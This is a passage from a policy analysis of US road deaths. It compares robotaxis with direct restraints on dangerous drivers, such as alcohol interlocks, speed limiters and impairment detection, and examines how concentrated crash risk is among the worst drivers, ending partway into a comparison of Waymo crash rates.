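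Total deaths can also fall while the people getting hurt change. Koopman imagines that every car becomes automated and annual road deaths in the US fall from about 40,000 to 10,000, but that all the dead are children in school-zone crosswalks, hit by speeding robotaxis that ran red lights. He stresses that he doesn't expect this, but he thinks the public would reject such a result despite the fall in deaths. He wants a rule against substantially increasing the risk to any identifiable group of road users.

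A reader on Koopman's site asked whether a few odd failures would be worth it if far fewer people died. Koopman answered that society will judge robotaxis incident by incident, even if that is not the best approach "on a purely utilitarian basis". This is a prediction about public opinion, which the reader could accept without changing his mind about what is right. But Koopman's concern matters especially for the argument from poor drivers, because much of that argument's appeal lies in protecting people who never chose the risk. If automation made passengers safer but pedestrians less safe, the argument would lose that appeal even if total deaths fell.

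Separate injury rates for pedestrians, cyclists and passengers would show whether risk is shifting from one group to another. Counting reports of blocked emergency vehicles and broken traffic laws per mile would cover some of the danger that crash rates leave out.

### From robotaxi rides to fewer dangerous drivers

Zipper and Koopman both argue that deaths per person matter more than deaths per mile, because a lower death rate per mile does not help if people travel many more miles. Zipper expects robotaxis to attract extra trips, drive around empty and draw passengers from transit. Privately owned automated cars might also encourage people to live hours from work.

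How much this matters depends on how safe the cars are. Zipper's 4 percent increase assumes that automated cars are only 20 percent safer than people and do all the driving. Crashes would rise only if a fleet with Waymo's crash rate added more than two miles for every average human mile it replaced. Koopman told Zipper that Waymo's cars in California drive about half their miles without a passenger, or roughly one empty mile for each occupied one. Those empty miles alone would not cancel the safety benefit if every passenger would otherwise have driven.

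Many passengers would not have, however, and those who would have are not equally dangerous. Suppose that robotaxis with a rate of 1 drive 100,000 miles a year in the hypothetical mixed town, where ten bad drivers have a rate of 22, the other ninety have a rate of 2, and the yearly total is 4. The effect depends on how their passengers would otherwise have traveled:

| Without robotaxis, the passengers would have | Change in yearly involvements | New total |
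|---|---|---|
| Driven, as the ten bad drivers | −2.1 | 1.9 |
| Driven, as ordinary drivers | −0.1 | 3.9 |
| Taken a bus that still runs | +0.1 | 4.1 |

The same robotaxis, driving equally well, could cut the town's crash involvements by more than half or slightly increase them. Their own crash rate is not enough to tell which is happening. Researchers would need to ask passengers how they would otherwise have traveled, especially late at night. They would also need to check whether drunk-driving crashes fall faster in places where robotaxis arrive, because passenger surveys leave out the people who drank and drove home anyway.

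## The case for restraining dangerous drivers directly

Robotaxis do not stop a drunk person from choosing to drive home instead. Some campaigners and officials want to start by limiting what the worst drivers can do in their own cars. They aim to raise the minimum standard of driving now, while everyone else continues to drive.

In 2023 a 19-year-old driving at 162 mph hit Patrick Kepp, a police lieutenant in Montgomery County, Maryland, who lost his legs. The driver was already known to law enforcement, according to WTOP's *New Virginia law lets judges put the brakes on extreme speeders*. Kepp now supports speed limiters for such drivers. Cases like his make restraint attractive because the authorities have already identified the dangerous driver and need only a way to slow the car.

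Automated driving takes over some of a driver's miles, while restraint lowers that driver's crash rate without requiring them to give up driving. But each measure works only on the people it reaches and the faults it targets. An alcohol interlock doesn't prevent speeding, for example, and a drunk person can still drive a car with a speed limiter at the limit.

| Measure | What it does | Whom it reaches |
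|---|---|---|
| Alcohol interlock | Keeps the car from starting until the driver passes a breath test | Convicted drunk drivers who have one installed |
| Built-in impairment detection | Would sense impairment and stop or limit the car | Eventually, anyone driving a new car |
| Intelligent speed assistance | Warns a speeding driver or holds the car's speed down | Buyers of new cars in the EU, and some repeat speeders in the US |
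| Speed camera | Produces a fine for speeding | Anyone who speeds past it with a readable plate |
| Graduated licensing | Limits when and with whom beginners drive | New drivers who get a license |
| Street design | Makes fast driving difficult | Everyone on that street |

### Alcohol interlocks

*Court Procedures for Handling Intoxicated Drivers*, a 2001 review, reports that the cutoff for an interlock's breath test is usually a blood alcohol concentration of 0.025 percent. That is less than a third of the 0.08 percent at which a driver is classed as impaired in federal statistics.

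Alcohol interlocks cut repeat offenses by about 64 percent while they are on the car, according to two meta-analyses described in *Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology*. All but one evaluation found that the benefit ends when the device is removed. Drivers who often fail the breath test are more likely to reoffend after removal, so a court could use the device's records to decide who should keep it longer.

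The evidence on crashes is weaker. *Do alcohol control policies work?* assesses a 2011 review that found strong evidence of fewer re-arrests but not enough evidence to judge the effect on crashes. It rates that review at high risk of bias and calls interlocks only "possibly beneficial". *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes* summarizes the same review as showing "no reduction" in alcohol-related crashes. That summary is too harsh, because a lack of good evidence for a reduction doesn't show that there was none.

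*Motor Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 review, describes two newer studies that compare states with different interlock laws. Kaufman and colleagues used data from 2004 to 2013 and found 15 percent fewer alcohol-related deaths where states required interlocks for everyone convicted of drunk driving. Teoh and colleagues used data from 2001 to 2019 and found 26 percent fewer drunk drivers in fatal crashes under such laws than in states with no interlock law, and 9 percent fewer under laws that covered only repeat offenders.

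The 26 percent figure is surprisingly large, because most drivers in alcohol-related fatal crashes have no recent drunk-driving conviction, according to *Epidemiology and Consequences of Drinking and Driving* (2003). Suppose 40 percent of them had one, and that interlocks prevent crashes as well as they prevent repeat offenses (64 percent). Installing a device for all of these offenders would cut the number of drunk drivers in fatal crashes by 26 percent (0.40 × 0.64). But the estimated installation rate in 2013 was only 20 percent, which would shrink the reduction to about 5 percent. Installation is presumably higher in states with strict laws, but some of the difference between states probably comes from people who avoid a first offense for fear of the penalty, or from those states' other measures against drunk driving.

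When courts offer offenders a choice between an interlock and a short license suspension, only 10 to 20 percent choose the interlock. *Court Procedures* concludes that most offenders apparently prefer to drive while suspended. More accept an interlock when the alternative is worse, such as house arrest with electronic monitoring.

### Built-in impairment detection

A device in every new car could stop drunk drivers who have never been caught. In the 2021 infrastructure law, Congress told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, to require one. The device must work passively, without any action by the driver. It can measure blood alcohol, monitor for signs of impaired driving, or both, and it must prevent or limit the car's operation if it detects impairment.

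The rule was due in November 2024. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, gives no new date and says that no car in production can passively determine whether a driver is over the legal alcohol limit. A public-private research program has worked on breath and touch sensors since 2008. Camera systems infer a driver's state from eye movements, facial features and drifting within the lane, but most systems on sale are designed to detect drowsiness, inattention or sudden illness. They may therefore help with other kinds of poor driving before drunk driving.

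False alarms are a serious problem because drivers are sober on nearly all trips. Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, and NHTSA warns that even 99.9 percent accuracy could produce millions to tens of millions of errors. The number could be higher still, because a system that checked every trip once and wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of sober drivers would produce about 227 million false alarms a year. It would catch nearly all of the 127 million drunk-driving episodes that federal health officials estimated for 2020, but about 64 percent of the drivers it stopped would be sober. A sober person who made 1,000 trips a year could expect to be stopped about once a year.

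Setting the alarm well above the legal limit should reduce these errors, since NHTSA finds the error rate too high around the limit, but it would let more moderately drunk drivers through. With a gentler response, such as a warning or a lower top speed, each error would do less harm. A gentler response might also be safer once the car is moving, because a car that stops in its lane can cause a crash.

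Opponents call the requirement a "kill switch". Fix's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026) argues that error-prone technology could strand sober drivers. Hoodline's *D.C. Pushes Car Kill Switch Plan* (2026) adds two other worries, surveillance and cars that won't move in an emergency. NHTSA shares some of these concerns and lists privacy, cybersecurity and public acceptance among the problems to solve before it can propose a rule. Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* rebuts social media posts that treat the technology as imminent.

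The requirement has survived so far. In January 2026 the House voted 268 to 164 against cutting off money for the rule. Representatives Chip Roy (*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-27*, 2026) and Eric Burlison (*Amendment Offered by Mr. Burlison of Missouri*, 2026) then drafted amendments to repeal the requirement outright. Dingell and Lujan (2025), by contrast, wrote to urge NHTSA's new head to implement it fully. According to Fix, the agency had still not issued a rule in late October 2026.

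### Speed limiters

Intelligent speed assistance finds the local speed limit from a digital map, a camera that reads road signs, or both. Passive versions only warn the driver. Active versions limit the car's speed, although most let the driver override them briefly.

The largest American trial of active speed limiters used New York City's own vehicles. *New York City Intelligent Speed Assistance Pilot Evaluation* (Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues, 2024) compared 270 vehicles that had limiters with 270 similar ones that did not, for 60 days before and 60 days after activation. The limiter stopped a vehicle from accelerating once it was 11 mph over the speed limit, but did not brake. Drivers could press a button to suspend it for 15 seconds in an emergency or when merging onto a highway. The researchers left out time spent in slow traffic, when nobody could have sped.

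Vehicles with limiters cut the share of the remaining time they spent more than 11 mph over the limit from 3.17 to 1.14 percent, a 64 percent reduction. For the comparison vehicles, that share rose from 3.13 to 3.43 percent. Speeding by less than 11 mph did not change, which is unsurprising because the device allowed it.

The city also installed limiters in vehicles with a history of speeding tickets or alerts. In 130 of these vehicles, severe speeding fell by 49 percent, while milder speeding rose slightly. The researchers call the reduction preliminary because it covers only the 30 days before and the 30 days after installation. This part of the trial also had no comparison group.

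Yahoodik and colleagues suggest that limiters help the worst drivers most. In the main trial, 109 of the 115 vehicles with the worst records improved, compared with 89 of the 116 with the best. Some of that difference would probably have appeared without a limiter, because vehicles with unusually bad records in one period tend to look more ordinary in the next. The trial measured speeding rather than crashes. Its drivers also used tracked vehicles that belonged to someone else, and a person who loves driving fast has more reason to tamper with a limiter in his own car.

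The European Union requires a weak form of restraint in all new cars. Since July 2024, every new car sold there has needed intelligent speed assistance, but the system only has to warn the driver with a sound or vibration. Drivers can override it or turn it off, but it must come back on each time the car starts. Before the rule existed, an EU-funded project forecast that speed assistance would cut road deaths in six countries by 19 to 28 percent if adoption were left to the market, and by 26 to 50 percent if governments required it. The project expected larger benefits from active systems than from warnings.

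American states have mostly chosen a stronger device for fewer people. Washington, D.C., passed the first such law in 2024, and on July 1, 2026, Virginia became the first state to put a program fully into effect. Boleman (2026) reports in *Virginia enacts first-of-its-kind speed limiter program for reckless drivers* that Virginia judges can order an active limiter for drivers convicted of reckless driving or excessive speeding. Washington state's 2025 law will make the device mandatory after certain offenses. IIHS argues in *Intelligent speed assistance in Washington* (2026) that fines don't change the behavior of some high-risk drivers, and that richer ones can just pay them.

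New York's law uses camera tickets instead of convictions, letting New York City require a speed limiter on any vehicle that gets 16 school-zone speed camera tickets in a year, according to Streetsblog NYC's *State Lawmakers Pass Gov. Hochul’s ‘Stop Super Speeders’ Proposal* (2026). The campaign group Families for Safe Streets says such vehicles are twice as likely as others to be in a crash that kills or seriously injures someone. If so, they are worth restraining, but they can account for only a small share of the city's serious crashes unless there are very many.

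Supporters of speed limiters sometimes overstate their benefits. GHSA's *As States Consider New Legislation, Guide Shares Steps to Advance High-Tech Solution* (2026) says intelligent speed assistance could prevent up to 22,000 fatal crashes a year. The same press release attributes just over 11,000 deaths in 2024 to speeding. To prevent 22,000 fatal crashes, limiters would also have to stop at least 10,000 that are not attributed to speeding.

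### Cameras, graduated licenses and street design

Speed cameras can catch a driver with no license and no record because they don't have to identify who is driving, although the fine usually goes to the vehicle's owner. They can also catch the same vehicle repeatedly without changing the driver's behavior. Streetsblog NYC reported that one Staten Island police officer had collected 547 speed and red-light camera violations since 2022. Cameras may deter ordinary drivers while giving the city a list of the drivers they fail to deter. New York's limiter law uses cameras for this second purpose.

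Narrow lanes, speed humps and tight corners limit speed by making fast driving uncomfortable for everyone, including drunk drivers, unlicensed drivers and drivers in stolen cars. These street designs don't prevent drunk driving, but a drunk driver does less damage at 20 mph than at 40. Davis (2026) wrote *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* for Transportation for America, a campaign group whose first principle is to put safety ahead of speed when designing streets.

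The New York trial provides limited evidence on both measures. Before the limiters came on, the city's vehicles spent 0.7 percent of their free-flowing time more than 11 mph over the limit on 25 mph streets, and 13.6 percent on 35 mph roads. Yahoodik and colleagues point out that only the 25 mph local streets have speed cameras, but those streets also have more traffic lights, stop signs, double-parked cars and pedestrians, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the cameras. Drivers' tendency to speed in proportion to the limit also affects the comparison, because 11 mph over is a proportionally larger excess on a 25 mph street than on a 35 mph road.

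A lower speed limit is quicker to introduce than a new street layout. Mayor Zohran Mamdani pledged to cut the limit to 15 mph at 800 school locations by the end of 2026, according to a headline carried with amNY's *State budget* (2026). Drivers who ignored the old limit can also ignore the new one, so a lower limit depends more on enforcement than a narrower street does.

Graduated licensing lifts restrictions on new drivers in stages. It typically requires supervised practice first, then restricts night driving and young passengers. It targets inexperience, which interlocks and cameras can't fix, and reduces beginners' exposure to the riskiest situations while they learn. It does nothing about an experienced driver who drinks or a teenager who drives without a license. GHSA and its partners suggest adding speed limiters for new drivers, which would limit a teenager's speed even when no parent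 is watching.

### Evasion, privacy and politics

About three-quarters of people who lose their license drive anyway, according to studies that the sponsor of Washington state's law cited in Fortune. A limiter or interlock in the car is harder to ignore, but the driver can borrow another car. New York's law therefore requires limiters on every vehicle registered to the offender, and lets officials block registration changes that look like evasion. In Virginia, tampering with a limiter can bring up to 12 months in jail, according to WTOP's *Virginia will be 1st state to order reckless drivers to install speed-limiting* (2025). A police officer who stops a car in New York may still not know that it is supposed to have a limiter, according to Streetsblog NYC.

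Privacy is a reasonable objection to a device that tracks a car's location. New York's lawmakers responded by requiring encryption, banning the sale of the data and keeping it out of most court proceedings. Drivers can also contest an order in court. Even with these protections, tracking is easier to justify for a few thousand repeat offenders than for every new car, because tracking every new car would also require people who have done nothing wrong to trust the system.

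Digital maps also contain errors. In New York, where highways run above and beside local streets, speed limiters sometimes applied the wrong limit, and staff had to correct the map by hand. A city can do this for its own fleet, but a national program would need reliable maps everywhere.

Political resistance tends to weaken these laws before they pass. An early version of New York's bill covered drivers with six speed or red-light camera tickets in a year, or about 150,000 people. Lawmakers raised the threshold to 16 and stopped counting red-light tickets, which cut the number to fewer than 18,000. The final law also exempts government vehicles and taxis. Yet in an IIHS survey of 1,802 drivers, described by Yahoodik and colleagues, 64 percent found a speed warning acceptable and 52 percent accepted a device that would prevent speeding. Frequent speeders were less accepting, which is one reason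 to make the technology compulsory for them.

### Compared with automated driving

The hypothetical mixed town, with ten bad drivers at a crash rate of 22 and ninety ordinary ones at 2, shows how much targeting matters. If a law reached only three of the ten bad drivers and cut their crash rates by 64 percent, the interlock figure for repeat offenses, it would prevent about 0.42 of the town's 4 crash involvements a year.

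Robotaxis with a rate of 1 could prevent as many by replacing 20,000 miles driven by the bad drivers. If they replaced only ordinary drivers, they would need to take over about 420,000 miles, nearly half of the driving those ninety people do. A street program that made everyone about a tenth safer would have the same effect. A restraint that misses most bad drivers can therefore do as much good as a much larger robotaxi service if that service mostly carries people who already drove carefully.

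Restraint can also start sooner. Yahoodik and colleagues estimate that installing a limiter takes hours and costs hundreds of dollars per vehicle, while rebuilding a road takes years and costs millions. Streetsblog NYC puts the full cost of a limiter at up to $1,500, though most programs rent them out. At its recent pace, Waymo's fleet covers roughly 190 million driverless miles a year, about a third of one percent of what people drove each year in the areas IIHS studied.

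Rules for new cars take much longer to have an effect than devices for offenders. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying its requirement for better automatic emergency braking from 2029 to 2031 (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). Even after such a rule takes effect, older cars without the technology stay on the road for many years. Built-in impairment detection, the restraint that would cover the most drivers, may therefore take as long to spread as automated driving.

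US deaths from impaired driving fell from more than 17,000 in 1990 to about 12,000 in 2023, according to a report published by GHSA and written by Cambridge Mobile Telematics, which sells driver-monitoring technology. The company credits laws, education, enforcement and technology, though safer cars and better medical care probably helped too. Campaigners for restraint can call this decline a success, but advocates of automation can cite the deaths that remain after more than three decades of effort as a reason to want something stronger.

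The full effect on crashes is unproven for both restraint and automation. The best limiter trial shows less speeding, and the best interlock evidence shows fewer repeat offenses, but how many crashes either device prevents is still somewhat uncertain. Waymo's low crash rate doesn't show whether dangerous drivers are driving less. Automation does have the advantage of addressing many kinds of poor driving at once, while restraint needs a different device or rule for each.

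Direct restraints and automated driving can also help each other. Patrick Hope, who sponsored Virginia's law, told Governing that he sees speed limiters as an alternative to jail or suspension, because most Americans need to drive to work, school and shops. Unlike a limiter, which lets a speeder keep driving, an interlock strands a drunk driver. If a robotaxi can take that person home, a judge has less reason to hesitate to order an interlock, and the driver has less reason to borrow a friend's car.

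## How much of the harm comes from the worst drivers

Automation and direct restraint can both do more good if a few dangerous drivers cause a large share of the harm. US crash records show how often drunk, speeding, distracted or drowsy drivers are involved in fatal crashes. The records are less useful for determining how many of the people killed would have lived if the driver had been sober and alert, or whether the same drivers are dangerous every month.

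### Deaths linked to each kind of poor driving

In 2024, 39,254 people died in traffic crashes in the United States. NHTSA projects 36,640 deaths for 2025 (Zhang and Steinbach, *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index*, 2026). The table below shows how many of the 2024 deaths happened in crashes involving each kind of poor driving, according to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes In 2024* (2026).

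| Behavior | Deaths in 2024 | Share of all deaths | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol impairment | 11,904 | 30% | Blood alcohol tests, with estimates for untested drivers |
| Speeding | 11,288 | 29% | Police judgment or a speeding charge |
| Distraction | 3,208 | 8.2% | Police reports |
| Drowsiness | 644 | 1.6% | Police reports |

The shares add up to about 69 percent, but that total counts some deaths more than once. If a drunk driver speeds and kills someone, both of the first two rows include that death. According to NHTSA's *Speeding* (2026), 37 percent of speeding drivers in fatal crashes were also over the 0.08 percent alcohol limit. If the same percentage of speeding deaths involved a drunk speeder, about 7,100 did not. Adding those to the 11,904 alcohol deaths gives roughly 19,000, or 48 percent of all road deaths.

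The share of deaths that involve a drunk or speeding driver is a better guide to the harm than the share of drivers who were drunk or speeding. Of the 41,912 drivers of cars and light trucks in fatal crashes, 32 percent were drunk, speeding or both. That figure makes the problem look smaller because the other 68 percent include careful people whom a drunk or speeding driver hit.

Alcohol probably contributed to most of the alcohol-related crashes, though some might have happened anyway. According to NHTSA's *Alcohol-Impaired Driving* (2026), about 68 percent of the alcohol-related deaths were in crashes where at least one driver had a blood alcohol concentration of 0.15 percent or more, nearly twice the legal limit.

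Most of the people who died were the drunk drivers themselves (61 percent) or their passengers (12 percent). The remaining 3,174 were outside the drunk driver's vehicle, including pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles. They made up 27 percent of alcohol-related deaths and about 8 percent of all road deaths. Distracted drivers are involved in fewer recorded deaths, but 47 percent of those killed were outside the distracted driver's vehicle, according to NHTSA's *Distracted Driving in 2024* (2026). Distraction therefore deserves more weight than the table suggests if the main aim is to protect the public from other people's driving.

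### What police reports miss

Even the alcohol figure is partly an estimate. NHTSA had alcohol test results for only 36 percent of drivers in fatal crashes in 2024, according to its *State Alcohol-Impaired-Driving Estimates*, and it uses a statistical model to estimate the missing results.

The speeding figure depends heavily on police judgment, because it includes driving too fast for the conditions as well as breaking the posted limit. Officers or prosecutors identified 18 percent of drivers in fatal crashes on dry roads as speeding, and 38 percent on icy roads. Some of the drivers on ice may have been under the posted limit, and a speed limiter would not have slowed those drivers.

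Police have more trouble identifying distraction because drivers are reluctant to admit it and some police forms have no field for it. IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026) matched nearly 17,000 crashes detected by safe-driving phone apps with police reports from four states. The apps recorded phone use within 30 seconds of impact in 7 percent of single-vehicle crashes and 8 percent of two-vehicle crashes, while police recorded it in less than 1 percent. Only three crashes had a police report that matched the app's record of what the driver was doing with the phone.

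These figures include drivers whose phones were only unlocked, perhaps to show a map, but IIHS found nearly as large an undercount when it excluded them. The drivers had also volunteered for safe-driving programs, so they may be more careful than most. Their phone use did not necessarily cause the crashes. NHTSA's *Driver Electronic Device Use in 2024* reports that observers saw 4.5 percent of drivers handling a device, so some phone use would come shortly before a crash even if it were harmless.

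A study that recorded people during ordinary driving implies a much higher estimate for all distraction, with a part in 29 percent of crashes and 10,546 deaths in 2019. That is more than three times the number of deaths police reports now attribute to distraction. But 10,546 is 29 percent of all road deaths that year, so the calculation appears to assume that distraction is as common in fatal crashes as in minor ones. That may not be true, because alcohol and speed play a larger part in fatal crashes. The real toll probably lies between the two estimates.

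Drowsiness is harder still to detect, because no roadside test exists for it and the crash usually wakes a driver who survives. *Wake Up Call 2026 Update* (Macek, 2026) compares several ways to estimate how common it is. In the most direct, researchers watched video of drivers' eyes in the minutes before 701 crashes, most of them minor, and judged that about 9 percent involved a drowsy driver. The figure for ordinary driving was 1.57 percent, so drowsiness was nearly six times as common before crashes.

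*Drowsy Driving in Fatal Crashes, United States, 2017–2021* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2024) gives the best available estimate, that 17.6 percent of fatal crashes involved a drowsy driver. This is about eleven times the share in police records. The researchers began with a sample of crashes that federal investigators had studied in depth. Even these investigators could not determine the driver's state in 41 percent of cases, or in 83 percent of cases where the driver died. The researchers used the known cases to work out how drowsiness varied with the time of day, the type of crash, the driver's age and other details, then applied those patterns to 208,727 drivers in fatal crashes.

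To test the model, the researchers hid some of the known answers and had it estimate them. Its estimate of the drowsy share was usually within about two percentage points. This test is reassuring only if the unknown cases resemble the known ones, but drivers who died are far more common among the unknown cases. The researchers give a range of roughly 12 to 23 percent for the drowsy share, while NHTSA cites estimates from 2 to 20 percent.

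The AAA Foundation's estimate also barely changed between 2017 and 2021, although the share of drivers who admitted to recent drowsy driving in its annual survey fell from 31 to 19 percent. Drivers may have become less willing to admit to it. But the model behind the estimate did not account for the year, so it could have missed a real decline.

The highest estimates for the four behaviors add up to about 106 percent, which is possible only because many drivers have several problems at once. The AAA Foundation estimates that a third of the drowsy drivers in fatal crashes had also been drinking.

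### What the 94 percent figure measures

The source of the claim that human error causes 94 percent of crashes does not support it, nor does it support the much narrower claim that poor drivers cause most of the harm. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015) assigns the critical reason to a driver in an estimated 94 percent of crashes, to a vehicle in 2 percent and to the environment in 2 percent, with the remaining 2 percent unknown. NHTSA says that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash."

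Suppose a driver with worn tires takes a wet, badly signed bend too fast and leaves the road. An investigator who has to choose one reason might choose the driver's speed, but better tires, a clearer sign or a gentler bend might also have prevented the crash. Better roads and vehicles might therefore prevent some of the 94 percent of crashes attributed to drivers, not just some of the other 6 percent. Investigators also inspected the vehicles only from the outside, so they could have missed internal faults.

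Leah Shahum, who directs the road safety group Vision Zero Network, says in Streetsblog USA's *The 94% Error* (2020) that the "myth" keeps communities from adopting effective policies and street designs.

The figure is even less useful as evidence about the worst drivers. Among the crashes with a driver-related reason, 41 percent involved a failure to notice something, and 33 percent involved a bad decision, such as misjudging a gap or driving too fast. Sleep and similar failures accounted for 7 percent. Some drivers in the first two groups were surely texting or driving recklessly, but careful drivers also overlook cyclists and misjudge gaps. The share of crashes with a driver-related reason could be almost as high if nobody drove drunk or exhausted.

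### How unevenly drivers share the risk

Researchers have to follow individual drivers to learn whether the same people repeatedly drive badly, because crash totals do not show this. The 100-Car Study followed 241 people. A later analysis sorted drivers into three groups by how often they crashed or nearly crashed. The last column of the table is a new calculation of each group's share of these events if everyone drove the same distance.

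| Group | Share of drivers | Crashes and near-crashes per 1,000 miles | Share of events at equal mileage |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 6% | 3.95 | 31% |
| Moderate risk | 12% | 1.75 | 27% |
| Low risk | 84% | 0.39 | 42% |

The shares of drivers add up to 102 percent because of rounding, so the last column is approximate. The high-risk drivers had about ten times the event rate of the low-risk drivers, close to the gap in the hypothetical mixed town. But they make up a smaller share of drivers than the town's worst drivers do, and they account for less than a third of events instead of more than half.

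These results come from a small group of volunteers, and 6 percent of them is between six and about fifteen people. The great majority of events were near-crashes, since the whole study logged only 82 crashes and even the low-risk rate would produce about 780 events over its 2 million miles. *Comparing Real-World Behaviors of Drivers With High versus Low Rates of Crashes* (Klauer, Dingus and colleagues, 2009) defines a near-crash as an event in which someone had to brake or swerve almost as hard as the vehicle could manage. A near-crash can count against a driver even when somebody else made the mistake.

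Luck also exaggerates the differences, because the analysis grouped drivers by the same events it then compared, and a year of crashes is too little data to separate bad drivers from unlucky ones. The worst 7 percent of drivers in Klauer and colleagues' study had at least three crashes or minor collisions in a year. If 100 equally risky drivers, one per car, had shared the study's 82 crashes at random, about five would still have had three or more, and those five would have accounted for a fifth of the crashes.

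Near-crashes are more informative than crashes because they are more common. The cars averaged about 20,000 miles each. Over that distance, a low-risk driver would have about 8 events and a high-risk driver about 79. A low-risk driver might have 14 by chance, but not 79. Chance could matter more for someone who drove only a few hundred miles, because a couple of unlucky events would greatly raise that person's rate.

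Klauer and colleagues found other signs that the differences were real. Even in ordinary driving, the drivers they labeled unsafe braked hard, turned sharply and swerved more often than the safe drivers. The unsafe drivers were also younger, with an average age of 27 compared with 39. Personality and other tests did little to predict who would have many crashes and near-crashes. How often drivers had milder close calls was a better predictor, which suggests that insurers or employers could identify risky drivers more easily by monitoring their driving than by interviewing them.

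A larger study, SHRP 2, followed more than 3,500 volunteers in six parts of the country from 2010 to 2013. *Overview*, a summary of the project, reports 1,541 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes over about 35 million miles. That is less than one crash for every two drivers, too few to rank individual drivers reliably by their crashes. The SHRP 2 drivers averaged about 0.12 crashes and near-crashes per 1,000 miles, less than a third of the rate for the 100-Car Study's low-risk group, so the 100-Car rates may not apply to drivers in general. The two studies must have counted events differently, recruited different kinds of drivers, or both.

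Companies that monitor commercial fleets have far more data, but they also sell products for finding and coaching risky drivers. In Samsara's data, the riskiest tenth of drivers accounted for 47 percent of crashes, and the riskiest 30 percent for 76 percent (Soderlund, *New report*, 2026). In Geotab's data, the riskiest tenth accounted for only about 20 percent (Work Truck, *North America Fleet Collisions Drop 38.7% as Risk Narrows*, 2026). These are the companies' own figures, and they depend on how each company ranks drivers. Samsara's own risk model considers circumstances as well as behavior, so a driver could rank as risky partly because of night shifts or difficult routes.

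Commercial drivers also differ from the public because employers can refuse to hire people with bad records and fire those who keep crashing, and presumably fewer people drive drunk at work than in their own time. Risk may therefore be more concentrated among private drivers than in either company's data. If the riskiest tenth of all drivers account for between a fifth and a half of crashes, they are worth targeting, but everyone else still accounts for at least half.

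### Habitual poor drivers and ordinary drivers on a bad day

A ranking of drivers can hide poor driving by the many people who each drive badly once in a while. Zhang and Steinbach surveyed 2,699 licensed drivers for the AAA Foundation in the summer of 2025 and asked what they had done in the previous 30 days. The table combines the answers "regularly" and "fairly often."

| Behavior in the past 30 days | Often | A few times | Once | Never |
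|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drove when possibly over the alcohol limit | 0.5% | 3.4% | 3.4% | 92.7% |
| Drove while struggling to keep eyes open | 1.2% | 8.5% | 10.7% | 79.6% |
| Typed or sent a message while driving | 3.2% | 16.5% | 8.0% | 72.2% |
| Changed lanes quickly or tailgated | 2.1% | 11.9% | 8.1% | 77.9% |
| Drove 15 mph over the limit on a freeway | 13.1% | 27.1% | 7.5% | 52.4% |

For every behavior, occasional offenders outnumber frequent ones, but each frequent offender takes dangerous trips more often. If "often" means ten trips a month and "a few times" means three, frequent offenders would make about 27 percent of the drunk trips and 60 percent of the trips with freeway speeding. If "often" meant twenty trips, their share of the drunk trips would rise to about 42 percent.

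A month is also a short time to judge a habit. Someone who drives drunk once a month would appear in the "once" column, although most people would call twelve drunk trips a year a habit. Drivers may also underreport their drunk driving, and half a percent of this sample is only about a dozen people.

The survey also leaves out people without a license, who include some of the most dangerous drivers. Among drivers in fatal crashes in 2024, 27 percent of those who were speeding had no valid license, compared with 14 percent of those who were not.

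Only 6 percent of drunk drivers in fatal crashes had a drunk-driving conviction on record from the previous five years, according to NHTSA. Many of the other 94 percent may have driven drunk before without being convicted. If ignition interlocks prevented 64 percent of the convicted drivers' fatal crashes, the number of drunk drivers in fatal crashes would fall by only about 4 percent, compared with 26 percent if 40 percent of those drunk drivers had convictions.

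Frequent speeders are more likely to have a record of speeding. Among drivers in fatal crashes, 23 percent of those who were speeding had a recent speeding conviction, compared with 15 percent of the others. But most of the speeding drivers had no recent speeding conviction.

Drowsy driving often depends more on a person's schedule than on recklessness. Macek cites a survey of 2,205 nurses in which 30 percent said they had dozed off while driving on their commute. Another study found that going 17 to 19 hours without sleep impaired people at least as much as a blood alcohol concentration of 0.05 percent. A nurse who drives home drowsy after a night shift may be among the safest drivers on her days off.

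These two kinds of poor driving call for different uses of automation. Automated cars can reduce the harm from habitual offenders only by replacing those people's driving, though courts can also order some of them to install a speed limiter or an ignition interlock.

An automated ride home would help the nurse, and she might welcome it, since she knows she is tired. A court order wouldn't help, because she has done nothing to attract one. If automated cars replaced a random tenth of all driving, they would remove about a tenth of the drowsy miles without anyone having to identify the drowsy drivers. If a service were easy to use when people tend to drive drunk or drowsy, much of its benefit could therefore come from replacing trips by people who were never listed as dangerous drivers. Frequent speeders are harder to reach, because many of them drive fast by choice and may not want to let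 a car drive for them.

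## Whether driverless cars crash less than people do

Replacing a drunk or tired driver with an automated car helps only if the automated car crashes less. Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than people would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and three methods of counting all show this. There is much less evidence about deaths, or about any other company's cars.

### Three ways of counting

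The largest comparison comes from Waymo itself. The company divides the number of crashes it must report to NHTSA by its mileage, then compares the result with a human crash rate calculated from police records and state mileage estimates for the same counties. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues used this method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million driverless miles. Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles. Injuries count whether the person was in the Waymo, in another car or on foot.

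Teoh and colleagues at IIHS used the same federal reports and published mileage, but they built their own human benchmark and decided for themselves which crashes to include. Their study stops at the end of 2024, and more than four-fifths of Waymo's driverless miles were driven after that.

The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, counted insurance claims by third parties who said that a Waymo had damaged their property or injured them. The results appear in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026), a paper on how insurers should price cover for automated cars.

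The table restates the results as counts. "Expected" means the number human drivers would have had over the same distance, calculated from each study's rates or percentages.

| Study | Driverless miles | What it counted | Waymo | Expected | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
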